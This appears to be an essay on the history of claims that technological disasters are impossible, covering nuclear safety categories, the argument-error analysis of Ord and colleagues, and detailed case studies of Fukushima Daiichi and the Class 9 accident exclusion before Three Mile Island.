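# The track record of arguments that a technological disaster is impossible

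## What it means to call a failure impossible

An impossibility argument is an argument that a named failure cannot happen, not just that it is unlikely. Engineers, scientists and regulators have made such arguments about nuclear reactors, nuclear weapons, radiotherapy machines and particle colliders. Some of the failures happened anyway, but no nuclear explosion has set the atmosphere alight and no collider has destroyed the Earth. People who build and study artificial intelligence now make similar arguments, for instance that a system cannot acquire a certain dangerous ability or could not escape human control.

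How much an argument that a disaster is impossible should reassure people depends partly on the track record of similar arguments, which is easy to misread. Accident inquiries examine only the dismissals that proved wrong, because nobody holds an inquiry into a disaster that didn't happen. Hindsight also distorts what people said beforehand, so someone writing years later may report that an engineer called an accident impossible when the engineer had called it improbable. Much of the vocabulary for distinguishing these claims comes from the nuclear power industry, which has argued since the 1950s about which accidents it may leave out of its plans.

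### Three meanings of "cannot happen"

Some claims that a failure is impossible are physical claims, meaning that the laws of physics rule out the event. For example, designers of water-cooled reactors can give the core a negative reactivity coefficient, which means that a rise in power changes conditions in the core in a way that slows the chain reaction. If this is true at every combination of power, pressure and temperature, the core damps any surge without a pump having to start or an operator having to notice.

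In a design claim, the event is physically possible, but the plant is designed to prevent it. For example, overheated reactor fuel can generate hydrogen, which burns only if it meets oxygen. Operators of boiling water reactors therefore fill the containment, the sealed structure that should hold radioactive material after an accident, with nitrogen. The premise of their argument is that the containment has no oxygen in it, and its scope is the inside of the containment while the reactor is producing power. The chemistry is beyond dispute, but whether the premise is true on a given day depends on the plant, and the argument does not cover hydrogen that leaks into other rooms.

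Under a probability claim, an event could happen but is so improbable that planners may ignore it. Strictly, this is not an impossibility argument. But if planners ignore an event, nobody builds anything to cope with it, so a plant ends up much as it would if the event were impossible.

People shift from one kind of claim to another, sometimes without noticing. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes a shift that the participants did notice. Until the mid-1960s, American reactor experts counted on the containment to keep radioactivity in, whatever happened to the core. In 1966, while reviewing two large new reactors, they recognised that a melted core might burn through its steel vessel and then breach the containment. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, recalled that he and his colleagues could no longer call a disastrous release impossible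 and had to argue instead that it was very improbable.

Others were slower to change their language. General Electric proposed making the emergency cooling system so redundant that a core meltdown would no longer be credible. A task force of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States, agreed. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade body, saw no need for research into extreme accidents because "a major meltdown would not be permitted to occur." That claim rested on a judgement about how reliably pumps and valves would work, so it was a claim about probability, even though it sounds like one about design.

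### How an improbable accident becomes an excluded one

Early on, the nuclear industry acknowledged that accidents could happen. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, quote a General Electric manager who told Congress in 1954 that accidents were possible however careful everyone was. Two years later, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission's panel of outside safety experts said that finding a hazard "acceptably low" was "a matter of competent judgment." No plant can withstand everything, so anyone who licenses a reactor has to decide what it must withstand.

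For decades, that line was usually called the "maximum credible accident", a term implying that anything worse was not credible. Mounfield writes in *safety issues siting nuclear power plants* that the phrase was common in the nuclear industry until the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, and that its meaning varied with the type of reactor. In a July 1965 reactor safety evaluation, which a blogger reproduced in *maximum credible accident getr* (2013), engineers called the probability of even this accident "extremely small" because the cooling and emergency shutdown systems would have to fail together.

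Regulators now use the term "design basis" for the set of events that a plant must withstand. The International Atomic Energy Agency's 2022 glossary defines a design basis accident as a postulated accident for which engineers design the facility using established, conservative methods, and in which any release of radioactive material stays within acceptable limits. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accidents and Transients* lists some accidents American designers analyse: the largest pipe attached to the reactor vessel breaks, a control rod shoots out of the core, or the largest cooling pump seizes.

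Nuclear accidents worse than those a plant must be designed to withstand are called "beyond design basis". The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Beyond design-basis accidents* defines these as sequences that are possible but that designers did not fully consider because someone judged them too unlikely. That judgement is easy to forget once the category has become a fixed list. The IAEA has since added a middle category, "design extension conditions", for accidents beyond the design basis that designers must still address, including some in which the core melts.

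Early judgements that a reactor accident was "too unlikely" rested on poor numbers, and some of the people who produced them knew it. WASH-740, a 1957 study for the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), estimated that the worst accident could kill 3,400 people. The commission polled experts, put the probability at around one in a million per reactor per year, and admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know the exact magnitude". When the AEC updated the study in the mid-1960s, one estimate allowed for a major accident every 500 years of reactor operation. Another put the probability between one in a hundred million and one in ten thousand trillion. Even at their closest, the two estimates differ by a factor of 200,000. Wellock reports that the regulatory staff found them useless, and the AEC did not publish the update.

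A few years later, a narrower dispute arose over whether a reactor's emergency shutdown system might fail when a routine disturbance called for it. General Electric put the odds at less than one in 400 trillion. The AEC's staff thought that such systems failed about once in a thousand demands. Multiplying failure rates can easily produce a very small number. If five devices each fail once in a thousand demands, and fail independently, all five will fail together once in a thousand trillion demands. But the calculation is invalid if a single fire or a shared manufacturing defect can disable them all, and such a defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a reactor in West Germany. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the AEC, called General Electric's figure "nonsense". All four American reactor vendors still maintained that the accident was not credible.

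Disputes like this one pushed regulators towards probabilistic risk assessment, a method that estimates how often accidents will happen from the failure rates of components and the sequences in which they fail. The method replaced much guesswork, but it did not settle what to do about an accident with a tiny computed frequency and intolerable consequences.

International nuclear safety guidance now uses the term "practical elimination" for accident sequences that no reasonable measure could mitigate and that could release a large amount of radioactivity, or release it before people nearby could take shelter or leave. To meet the definition in the IAEA's 2024 safety guide, *Design Extension Conditions and the Concept of Practical Elimination*, designers must show that such sequences are "either physically impossible or, with a high level of confidence, extremely unlikely to arise". A reader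 who sees "practically eliminated" in a safety report therefore cannot tell from the term alone whether the designers claim that a sequence is physically impossible or only that it is extremely unlikely.

Under the guide, designers should prefer to show that an event is physically impossible, and this claim must follow from the laws of nature. It may not depend on operators or on active components, such as pumps, that need power or a signal to work. Meeting a probability target is not enough on its own to justify the weaker claim, and emergency planning has to continue either way. For some events, only the weaker claim is available. No safety system could cope if the main reactor vessel burst, so the case for ignoring a burst rests on good steel, careful manufacture and repeated inspection. Some countries call this "incredibility of failure".

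The guide's examples suggest that the line between physics and design is less clear than the definition implies. In one, a slug of water without boron, an element that absorbs neutrons, rushes into the core and sets off a surge of power. The IAEA treats this as physically impossible if the designers can show that only a limited volume of such water could get in. The physics may be sound, but the limit on the volume depends on the pipes and tanks, and somebody could get it wrong or change it later.

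The IAEA is fully revising its underlying design requirements to cover newer types of reactor. The plan for the revision, *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2025), keeps both parts of the definition.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

All these categories sort events by how likely they are if the analysis is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, asked what happens when one allows for the analysis being wrong. They were writing at the University of Oxford during a public dispute over whether a new particle collider could destroy the Earth, but their reasoning applies to any safety argument. Let X mean that the catastrophe occurs and A that the argument is sound. The experts who write a safety report can offer only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe given that their argument is sound. What everyone else wants is P(X), and the axioms of probability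 connect the two:

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

The term P(not A) is the argument error, the chance that the argument itself is unsound.

Suppose that a report puts the risk of some catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, and a reader gives it only a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw. Even if it is flawed, the catastrophe remains unlikely, say one in a thousand again. Then

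P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001001

which is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term. If the catastrophe did occur, the likeliest explanation by far would be a mistake in the report, and hardly anyone should conclude that a one-in-a-billion event had come up.

If the report called the catastrophe impossible instead of giving it a probability of one in a billion, P(X|A) would be zero and the other terms would stay the same. The total would be exactly one in a million, so a sensible reader's estimate would fall by about a tenth of one per cent.

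The formula's result depends heavily on P(X|not A), the number people know least about. A bad argument can still have a true conclusion. If the catastrophe would be a one in a billion event even if the argument is wrong, the reported figure stands, but if it would be a one in ten event, the total rises to one in ten thousand. In the collider case, Ord and colleagues accept that nobody has much idea what value to use. They also limit the method to risks that combine a very low reported probability with very high stakes. For other risks, allowing for argument error might turn 10% into 10.001%, which changes no decision, or add a one in a million chance of a house fire, which is too small to be worth anybody's attention.

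One objection is that doubt about an argument could lower the risk estimate as easily as raise it. That is true in general, but an estimate close to zero has almost no room to fall. Another objection is that every argument might be flawed, so no amount of work can ever bring reassurance. The reply is that a second, independent argument reduces the danger, because both would have to fail. If two fully independent arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million.

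A critic might also object that this reasoning forbids everything, even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that a falling pencil will not end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that no plausible mechanism links pencils to catastrophe, so not dropping the pencil seems just as risky. That seems right, and it means that argument error deserves attention when someone can describe how the disaster could happen and we are relying on the argument to rule it out.

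The paper also considers the possibility that its own argument is wrong. If the chance of that is 90%, and the original report's figure is correct in that case, the estimate is still about one in ten million, a hundred times the reported figure.

### Theory, model and calculation

An argument can break in more than one place, and the authors divide the places into three. The theory is the general science behind the argument. The model applies that science to the particular system, and the calculation turns the model into an answer. For the argument to be sound the theory and the model must be adequate, which means accurate enough for the purpose, and the calculation must be correct. Newton's mechanics is adequate for the path of an asteroid and hopeless for an electron in an atom. Since arithmetic can go wrong whether or not the science is right, they write

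P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation correct)

Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth is an example of an argument that failed because its theory was incomplete. He used the planet's temperature and the way heat flows through it to calculate an age of 20 to 40 million years. Nobody then knew about radioactive decay, which supplies additional heat.

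Model errors are more mundane mistakes in choosing what to include and what to assume. Someone predicting an asteroid's path has to decide whether to include the other planets or only the Earth and the Sun. Someone assessing a reactor has to decide which pipes can break and how long the power can stay off, and guess what tired operators will do. If an argument has a false premise or leaves out the part that fails, that mistake is usually a model error.

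A calculation error caused NASA to lose the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. A bug in a search routine in the standard Java libraries went unnoticed for nine years because it appeared only with very large lists. The Java bug is more worrying for safety work, where extreme inputs matter most.

The boundaries between these kinds of error are not sharp. A geologist who left out radioactivity today would be making a model error, as the paper points out, because the theory is now well known. The paper's classification of the 1996 Ariane 5 rocket explosion, which a leftover piece of code set off, as a calculation error is also debatable. A bug in the machine's software differs from a bug in the code that computes a risk. If a safety argument rests on the premise that the machine's software works, a bug in that software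 makes the premise false, which is closer to a model error.

### Which cases count

To count as a failed impossibility argument, a claim should have been made before the disaster and should name a failure specific enough that people could later tell whether it had happened. The person making the claim should have had relevant authority, as a designer, an operator, a regulator or a scientist whose judgement others relied on. The claim should also be on record, in a document or testimony that others can check.

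The vendors' position on failed shutdowns passes all four tests. The vendors named the event, General Electric gave a figure, and the regulators they were trying to persuade kept the papers. The Atomic Industrial Forum's claim about meltdowns does less well, because the Forum didn't name a plant or say how a meltdown would happen. WASH-740 does not qualify, because the AEC called the accident very improbable and said it could not know how improbable.

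Weinberg's account of what experts believed before 1966 is a recollection, so it is weaker evidence than a paper from the time would be. Some evidence from the period supports it. Draft design rules of 1965 required the containment to survive even a complete failure of emergency cooling, and the AEC softened that language two years later.

Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954, meets the criteria only in part. Its designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. They had authority and made their prediction in advance, but predicting a range is not the same as saying that a larger yield was impossible.

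An argument that a disaster is impossible still needs checking if the disaster never occurs, because its absence may be luck. A one-in-a-thousand risk taken once will nearly always pass without harm. Later evidence that the reasoning was right supports the argument, and the absence of the disaster adds little to that.

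## Fukushima Daiichi, 2011: the long power loss and the hydrogen explosion

Fukushima Daiichi is a nuclear power station on the Pacific coast of Japan, where the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) ran six reactors. On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake and the tsunami that followed cut off almost all of the station's electricity. Fuel melted in three reactors, and over the next four days hydrogen exploded in the buildings of Units 1, 3 and 4. About 150,000 people had to leave their homes, according to *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012), by a commission appointed by Japan's parliament, the National Diet.

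Japanese nuclear authorities had dismissed the possibility of both the long power loss and the explosion. For two decades, a government guideline exempted designers from planning for a long power loss. A few hours before the first building blew up, one man said in conversation that there would be no explosion.

### The blackout guideline

Shutting down a reactor ends the chain reaction, but the radioactive material in the fuel keeps giving off heat, which pumps have to carry away. The pumps normally run on grid power, with diesel generators as backup. In a station blackout, both are lost, and the operators have only batteries, if those still work, and a few cooling systems that can run on the reactor's own steam.

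In 1990 Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission, which wrote the country's reactor safety guidelines, endorsed one on how much power loss designers had to plan for. As translated by a contributor to the Physics Forums discussion *Fukushima Management and Government Performance*, it held that "it is not necessary to consider prolonged full AC electric power supply loss" because plant owners can expect to restore the transmission lines or repair the emergency generators. The Japan Times reported in *Nuclear power plant collusion* (2012) that "prolonged" in practice meant 30 minutes or longer. According to another passage in the same translation, designers need not assume any blackout if a plant's emergency supply is reliable enough, for example because it runs all the time.

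The commission's guidelines had no legal force, but Japanese officials told the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, that plant owners followed them as if they were binding.

By the guideline's reasoning, the plant might well lose power, but someone would soon repair a power line or a generator, so a long outage would require both kinds of repair to fail. This is a claim about probability, and it is sensible as long as whatever damages the lines does not also damage the generators.

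In the United States, by contrast, the NRC issued a rule in July 1988 requiring nuclear plants to show that they could withstand a station blackout, the loss of all alternating current, and restore power afterwards. American plants came close to a blackout four times up to 1998, in hurricanes, tornadoes and similar events, according to the Atomic Energy Society of Japan (AESJ).

The Nuclear Safety Commission knew that other countries had begun to require such preparations, and in the early 1990s one of its working groups discussed revising the guideline. In October 1992 the commission's secretariat asked the power companies to "write a composition" on why long blackouts called for no countermeasures. The working group put TEPCO's text into its report, and no new measures followed. The request became public only after the accident, when The Japan Times described the papers in *Watchdog let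 utilities justify omitting nuclear plant power supply safety steps* (2012).

The Diet commission gives a similar account but names a different regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA). It says NISA told the operators that they could ignore a blackout because the probability was small and other measures were in place, and then asked them to write up the rationale. NISA did not exist until 2001, so if both accounts describe the same episode, the newspaper's version fits the date better. The commission had to use its legal powers to get the evidence from NISA, which had ignored several requests.

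In both versions, the regulator chose its answer first, then asked for supporting reasons from the companies that would have had to pay if the answer had been different. A reader who knew this would have had grounds to assign a high probability to the argument being wrong, even before reading it.

The 1990 guideline has most of the features of a failed impossibility argument. The commission had the authority to write it, did so two decades before the accident, and specified an event of definite length, but did not use the word "impossible". In the Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations' *Wrap-up and Recommendations*, Yotaro Hatamura, the engineer who chaired the government's inquiry, later described the premise behind the plant as "an extended station blackout will not happen". His wording is stronger than the guideline's, but it seems a fair description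 of how TEPCO built and ran the plant, because the company had prepared nothing for a long blackout.

### Why nobody could restore the power

The earthquake struck at 14:46. The three running reactors shut down automatically. The shaking cut off the grid supply, and the diesel generators started. At about 15:37 the tsunami reached its peak and flooded the generators, the seawater pumps and the wiring. Units 1, 2 and 4 also lost battery power, while Unit 3 kept it until the early hours of 13 March. One air-cooled generator at Unit 6 kept working.

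So within an hour, one earthquake had knocked out the plant's power lines and, through the tsunami, its generators. On the coast of Japan, an earthquake strong enough to bring down power lines is also likely to cause a large tsunami, so having both lines and generators gave little more protection than having one of them. The possibility of a shared cause of failure also invalidated the tiny failure rates that American reactor vendors once calculated for emergency shutdown systems.

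The argument also left out the switchboards that carry electricity from a repaired line to the pumps. The Diet commission found that the wave had flooded those too. Even if grid power had come back that evening, the crews would have had to rebuild part of the plant's wiring before they could use it. They were also working in the dark among debris and open manholes, and strong aftershocks kept interrupting them.

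All this made the 30-minute limit look very optimistic. That evening TEPCO staff told Prime Minister Naoto Kan that the batteries behind the cooling systems of Units 1 to 3 would last about eight hours, according to the government Investigation Committee's *Emergency Responses Required and Taken by Governments and Other Bodies*. Unit 1's batteries had already failed. TEPCO's later analysis suggests that the water there fell below the top of the fuel at about 18:10 and that fuel damage began at about 18:50, a little over three hours after the wave. Steam-driven pumps cooled Unit 3 until the morning of 13 March and Unit 2 until the afternoon of 14 March.

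The two inquiries suggest different answers to whether a plant that had planned for a long blackout would have avoided the disaster. The Diet commission concluded that once the batteries had failed too, workers with so little training and preparation could not have changed the outcome. The Investigation Committee was more critical of the staff. At Unit 3, the operators switched off a working pump before they had another way to get water into the reactor, which then received none for more than six hours. At Fukushima Daini, a sister plant hit by the same tsunami, the operators generally checked that a replacement worked before they switched to it. The comparison is a little unfair, since Daini still had power from the grid and its staff were under much less strain.

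The two inquiries agree that TEPCO had left its workers badly equipped. When the ministry in charge of nuclear power started work on measures against severe accidents in 1992, it considered only causes inside the plant, such as broken machinery and human error, and not earthquakes or tsunamis. It also left the measures to the companies' discretion. TEPCO therefore had no manual for restoring instruments or opening vents without power, had trained nobody to do it, and kept no stock of the equipment needed. Workers collected batteries from cars to get a few gauges working. American regulators had ordered plants to take extra precautions after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001. The Diet commission thought the accident might have been preventable if NISA had passed these precautions on and TEPCO had adopted them.

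### The height of the wave

The blackout guideline might never have mattered if no tsunami could have reached the generators. TEPCO obtained its licences for Fukushima Daiichi between 1966 and 1972 on the assumption that the highest tsunami would be 3.1 metres. Engineers took that figure from the highest wave observed at the port of Onahama, about 40 kilometres to the south, after the Chilean earthquake of 1960. TEPCO later revised the figure and, in 2008, calculated much larger ones. The heights below come from the inquiry's final report and the Investigation Committee's *Executive Summary of the Interim Report* (2011).

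| Date | Basis | Height at the plant |
|---|---|---|
| 1966–72 | Highest wave observed at Onahama in 1960 | 3.1 m |
| 2002 | Historical records, using a standard engineering method | 5.7 m, later 6.1 m |
| 2008 | An earthquake like that of 1896, moved to the sea off Fukushima | 9.3–15.7 m |
| 2008 | A model of the tsunami of the year 869 | 8.6–9.2 m |
| 11 March 2011 | The actual tsunami | More than 15 m |

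A cross-section in the Diet commission's report shows the main buildings on ground 10 metres above sea level and the seawater pumps at 4 metres. A 9-metre wave would submerge the pumps, and a 15-metre wave would also flood the buildings that housed the emergency generators.

The 2002 figure came from a method compiled by the Japan Society of Civil Engineers, which estimated the largest likely tsunami from historical waves that had left reliable traces. The method excluded tsunamis from before written records, and the engineers did not warn where it might fail. A few centuries of good records are a poor guide to a wave that comes once in a thousand years. The Diet commission also found that the power companies had been improperly involved in creating the method, and that NISA had accepted it as a standard without examining it.

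In July 2002, a government earthquake research body warned that a "tsunami earthquake", which raises a far bigger wave than its shaking would suggest, could happen anywhere along a long stretch of the Japan Trench, including the part off Fukushima. One had devastated the Sanriku coast, to the north, in 1896. In 2008, TEPCO calculated that a similar earthquake off Fukushima could produce a wave of up to 15.7 metres. A few months later, it used a model of the Jogan tsunami of 869 and got about 9 metres.

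TEPCO's executives decided, for technical reasons, that these results showed only possibilities and that such a tsunami was unlikely. The 15-metre figure was hypothetical because it depended on placing an earthquake some 200 kilometres down the coast from where it had occurred, in an area with no record of one. The 9-metre figure depended on an unfinished model of the Jogan tsunami. The company asked the civil engineers to study the question, planned a survey of old tsunami deposits along the coast, and kept its defences as they were.

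This defence has some merit. No earthquake specialist had predicted that several sections of the fault would slip almost together and produce a magnitude 9.0 earthquake. The 2008 calculation came close to the actual tsunami height, but it assumed a different earthquake. TEPCO was also not alone in discounting the warning. When the government's disaster council drew up its plans for this coast, its officials left out areas with no recorded large earthquake because nobody could estimate the odds of one there. Specialists on the council's committee objected but were overruled. The Investigation Committee accepted that the officials' approach was reasonable up to a point, and Hatamura admitted that all of this is much easier to see in hindsight.

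TEPCO treated the uncertainty of the 15-metre figure as a reason to keep the 6-metre one, but the 6-metre figure also rested on incomplete science, and on a method that ignored any tsunami without good records. If nobody knows where along a trench the next great earthquake will strike, it is sensible to consider a wide range of possible wave heights, and the top of that range was above the ground on which the reactors stood.

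The Investigation Committee's interim report similarly concluded that TEPCO should have acted, because natural hazards are very uncertain, people can study only a few past tsunamis closely, and a wave far above the design height would disable many safety systems at once. TEPCO could have acted on an uncertain figure without building a 15-metre sea wall. Spare batteries, a generator on high ground and some practice with fire engines would have cost much less, and would have been useful after other accidents too.

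The committee also examined the phrase "beyond the scope of assumptions", which officials and TEPCO executives used constantly after the accident. The phrase can mean that the best available science could not have predicted an event. It can also mean that people knew an event was possible but set a lower limit on what they would prepare for, because they could not prepare for everything, and the event then far exceeded that limit. The committee thought the first meaning applied to the earthquake's magnitude and the second to the tsunami. The Diet commission was blunter and called the whole accident "manmade".

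Some of TEPCO's actions suggest that it was not simply waiting for better science. On 3 March 2011 it asked the government's earthquake researchers to soften a forthcoming report so that readers would not think tsunamis like the one in 869 happened often. On 7 March, four days before the earthquake, it gave NISA its high wave estimates for the third time, and NISA again ordered nothing. The Diet commission found that TEPCO had used a biased probability calculation to argue that a large tsunami was unlikely, while also arguing that probability methods were too uncertain to base tsunami safety on.

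The commission also found that, from 2006, TEPCO and the regulators both knew that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. In 2008, TEPCO had a calculation in which a tsunami did reach that level. Together, these findings described how a long station blackout could start at Fukushima Daiichi. They left the 1990 guideline with little support, even if such a blackout was considered unlikely.

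In its 2015 report on the accident, the International Atomic Energy Agency likewise blamed a widespread assumption in Japan that the country's plants were too safe for an accident on this scale.

### How a damaged reactor makes hydrogen

The blackout led to the explosions through a chemical reaction. Reactor fuel sits inside thin tubes of zirconium alloy. Engineers chose zirconium because it absorbs few neutrons and resists corrosion in hot water, but at high enough temperatures it loses that resistance and reacts with the water.

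Without cooling, the water around the fuel boils away and the tops of the tubes emerge into steam. Steam carries off heat much less well than water does, so the tubes heat up. Somewhere around 1,000 °C the zirconium starts to react quickly with the steam, taking its oxygen and leaving the hydrogen:

Zr + 2H₂O → ZrO₂ + 2H₂

The reaction gives off heat, which makes the tubes hotter and speeds up the reaction until the metal or the steam runs out. Each kilogram of zirconium yields about 44 grams of hydrogen. TEPCO's *Analysis of the hydrogen explosion at the Unit-1 Reactor Building* assumes that the core of Unit 1 made about 800 kilograms of hydrogen, which would take roughly 18 tonnes of zirconium.

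The hydrogen leaves the reactor with the steam and collects in the containment. Much of the steam condenses there in a large pool of water, but the hydrogen does not, so the pressure rises. Hydrogen can burn in ordinary air at concentrations above about 4 per cent, but the containment is filled with nitrogen and has almost no oxygen to support a fire.

Nitrogen does not remove the hydrogen, however, which stays in the containment as the pressure rises. The containment's largest joint is at the top, where a steel lid bolts onto a flange. Under enough pressure, the lid lifts very slightly and gas leaks past the seal. At Unit 1, the hydrogen most likely escaped there, seeped around the concrete plug above the lid, and gathered on the fifth floor of the reactor building, a large room full of air with steel-panel walls.

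TEPCO's engineers used a computer model to try to work out the rest. In their main case, about 134 kilograms of hydrogen leaked out, around a sixth of what the core had made. It reached a concentration of about 8 per cent on the fifth floor and ignited there. The explosion blew off the walls, which were held by bolts that would give way at an excess pressure of 16 kilopascals, about a sixth of normal atmospheric pressure. Nobody knows what ignited the gas or exactly how much there was.

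The engineers also tested whether some hydrogen had leaked from pipes on the fourth floor, which mattered to the dispute over who was to blame. The Diet commission suspected that the earthquake had damaged Unit 1 before the tsunami arrived, and it had witnesses who saw water leaking on the fourth floor just after the shaking. If the pipes had broken then, the tsunami would not have been the only cause of the accident. In TEPCO's model, a leak on the fourth floor sent violent blasts down to the third floor and below, where inspectors had found no significant explosion damage. The result supports a leak through the lid. TEPCO had an interest in that answer, but others can check the model against the damage to the building.

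### Haruki Madarame's assurance

Kan had worried about an explosion from the start. At about 17:42 on 11 March, when ministers asked him to declare a nuclear emergency, he wanted to know whether the plant might explode or melt down, but the officials could not give him a clear answer. Haruki Madarame, a nuclear engineer and the chair of the Nuclear Safety Commission, joined the group that evening as its expert adviser. At about 06:15 the next morning, he and Kan set off for the plant, where they met the site superintendent, Masao Yoshida, at about 07:11.

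That morning Madarame told Kan that there would be no explosion. Unit 1's reactor building exploded at 15:36.

Madarame later defended the statement as true of the containment. He was right that hydrogen would not explode there, because the containment held nitrogen. The explosions at Units 1, 3 and 4 all took place outside it, in the reactor buildings.

Kan, however, wanted to know whether any part of the plant was going to explode, and he had to decide on evacuations and was about to walk around the site. To someone in his position, "there will be no explosion" covers the building as well. Madarame's argument applied only to the containment, but he stated his conclusion without that limit, and Kan had no way to tell.

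The defence also assumes that the containment will not leak, because nitrogen prevents an explosion only while the hydrogen stays in it. By that morning this was a poor assumption. During the night ministers had been discussing how to vent the containment and asking Madarame for advice. Venting lets gas out when the pressure inside threatens to break the containment. The NRC has described how, in boiling water reactors with weak ducts, the pressure can burst the ducts during venting and release the gas into the reactor building.

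Unit 4 illustrates the same point more vividly. Its reactor was out of service for maintenance on 11 March, but hydrogen from Unit 3 flowed back through the ventilation system into Unit 4's building, which exploded on 15 March. An argument about the air inside Unit 4's own containment would have been correct, but it would not have ruled out this explosion.

Madarame had very little information. TEPCO did not know what state its reactors were in, and he was giving advice in the middle of the night to people who wanted firm answers. Hydrogen may well have been collecting on the fifth floor already, but he could not have known that. The gas may have been flammable for as long as ten hours before it ignited, or since about half past five that morning, before he and Kan had left Tokyo. Even without knowing this, he could have seen that his answer depended on a sealed containment.

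Unlike the guideline, Madarame's remark comes from a conversation and was not recorded in a safety report. But he has defended it and explained what he meant, so there is little doubt that he made it.

That evening, Madarame hedged when he should have given a firm answer, the opposite of his mistake in the morning. Soon after 18:00, Kan asked whether pumping seawater into Unit 1 could restart the chain reaction, and Madarame did not rule it out. Ichiro Takekuro, a senior TEPCO official in the room, then telephoned Yoshida and pressed him to stop the seawater while the Prime Minister's Office considered the question. The Investigation Committee was scathing that none of the several nuclear experts present told Kan that a restart was not a serious possibility, or that leaving the reactor without water was plainly the greater danger. Refusing to rule anything out also carries risks, and on 12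 March it could have led to serious harm.

### What Oak Ridge had already worked out

Madarame was reasoning about a kind of failure that engineers already knew about. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 had shown them that a damaged core could make enough hydrogen to burn, and in the 1980s researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee studied what severe accidents would do to the buildings around boiling water reactors.

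They mainly wanted to know whether the reactor building could help. If gas escapes from the containment, an intact building can trap some of the radioactive material and pass the rest through filters. S. R. Greene, who led much of this analysis, set out the questions in a 1988 workshop paper, *The role of BWR secondary containments in severe accident mitigation*. Greene explained that these buildings were not designed to cope with a severe accident but might reduce the harm from one. The studies covered three American plants, Browns Ferry, Peach Bottom and Shoreham. The first two have the same basic type of containment as Fukushima's Unit 1.

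A reactor building cannot filter anything once its walls are gone, so hydrogen mattered a great deal. A review from the National Academies Press describes a 1990 paper in which Greene examined whether burning hydrogen could destroy the building. Greene concluded that reactor buildings fail at low pressures and that even a slow burn would produce far more pressure than they can take. TEPCO's figure of 16 kilopascals for the walls of Unit 1 fits that conclusion well.

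The technical literature covered hydrogen burning in the reactor building some twenty years before it happened in Japan. A specialist could therefore have described the failure in advance, including the route the gas would take and why the walls would fail, though this does not show that Madarame or TEPCO had read Greene's work.

### Why Japanese regulators did not look outside the containment

Madarame's unstated premise, that the containment would hold, was close to official doctrine in Japan. In 2006 his commission set up a working group to bring the country's emergency plans into line with new international policies, which assumed that a severe accident could happen. Under these policies, people within 3 to 5 kilometres of a plant were to leave as soon as a release threatened, before it began.

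NISA objected strongly. It was convinced that containment damage would not occur in Japan, and it thought the existing plans were good enough. This was much closer to an impossibility argument than anything in the blackout guideline. The plans assumed only a small leak, and the Investigation Committee found that they made no allowance for a large release from a damaged or vented containment.

NISA also opposed the changes to emergency planning because it had spent years persuading people who lived near the plants that a major accident would not happen. It said that it would find it very hard to now tell them to prepare for one. NISA's director-general reportedly told the commission over lunch that the public had at last calmed down about emergency planning, and that the commission should leave the subject alone. The commission put off the changes.

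An assurance that NISA had given to calm the public had thus become a reason not to check whether it was true. The Diet commission noticed more generally that regulators, having committed themselves to the idea that the plants were safe, were reluctant to write any new safety rule that implied otherwise. A flaw in the safety argument can then go unnoticed for a long time, because the people best placed to find it have a reason not to look.

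During the accident, many people near the plant left with only basic necessities, and some moved into areas with high radiation because nobody had told them where the radiation was spreading.

Hatamura closed the government inquiry with general lessons, the first of which was headed "Things that are possible happen. Things that are thought not possible also happen." He urged engineers to work out what could logically happen, using past accidents in Japan and abroad, and to stop treating a low probability as a reason not to prepare. Following that advice would have been enough to anticipate the long blackout and the hydrogen in the reactor building, since other people had already described both. He also wanted engineers to allow for events that nobody had described.

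## Three Mile Island, 1979: an excluded accident and a false alarm

Three Mile Island is a nuclear power station near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979, its second reactor lost much of its cooling water through a stuck valve, and part of the core melted. For years, American regulators had left accidents this severe out of their environmental reviews of new plants, judging them too improbable to discuss. Within days of the accident, some regulators made the opposite mistake and warned of an explosion inside the reactor that could not have happened.

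### What "Class 9" left out

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 made federal agencies describe the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. To define which nuclear plant accidents these descriptions had to cover, the AEC proposed an annex to its licensing rules on 1 December 1971. The annex sorted accidents into nine classes, from trivial to very serious. Applicants had to estimate the consequences of Classes 2 to 8. They could skip Class 1 because it was trivial, and Class 9 because it was so improbable.

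Class 9 meant a succession of failures more severe than anything in the design basis. In the annex, the AEC conceded that the consequences could be severe, but held that the probability was "so small that their environmental risk is extremely low". Risk here means probability multiplied by consequences, so the argument required a probability low enough to offset the severe consequences. The AEC gave no figure for it, only reasons for confidence such as multiple physical barriers, quality assurance, regular testing and conservative design. *Nuclear Power Plant Accident Considerations Under the National Environmental Policy Act*, the 1980 NRC policy statement that withdrew the annex, reports that critics complained at the time that no analysis supported the conclusion.

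The annex never became a final rule, but the AEC and its successor, the NRC, followed it as a proposal for more than eight years. Most environmental statements repeated its conclusion. NRC staff made an exception for a proposed fleet of floating plants. They thought a meltdown was no more likely there than on land, but a molten core could drop straight into the water and spread radioactive material. They also looked at Class 9 accidents for the Clinch River breeder reactor, whose design differed greatly from that of ordinary plants. The NRC's *Item 33 NEPA Review Accident Risks* explains that both projects suffered long delays, apparently because the applicants had not realised that the exclusion covered only a limited range of designs and sites.

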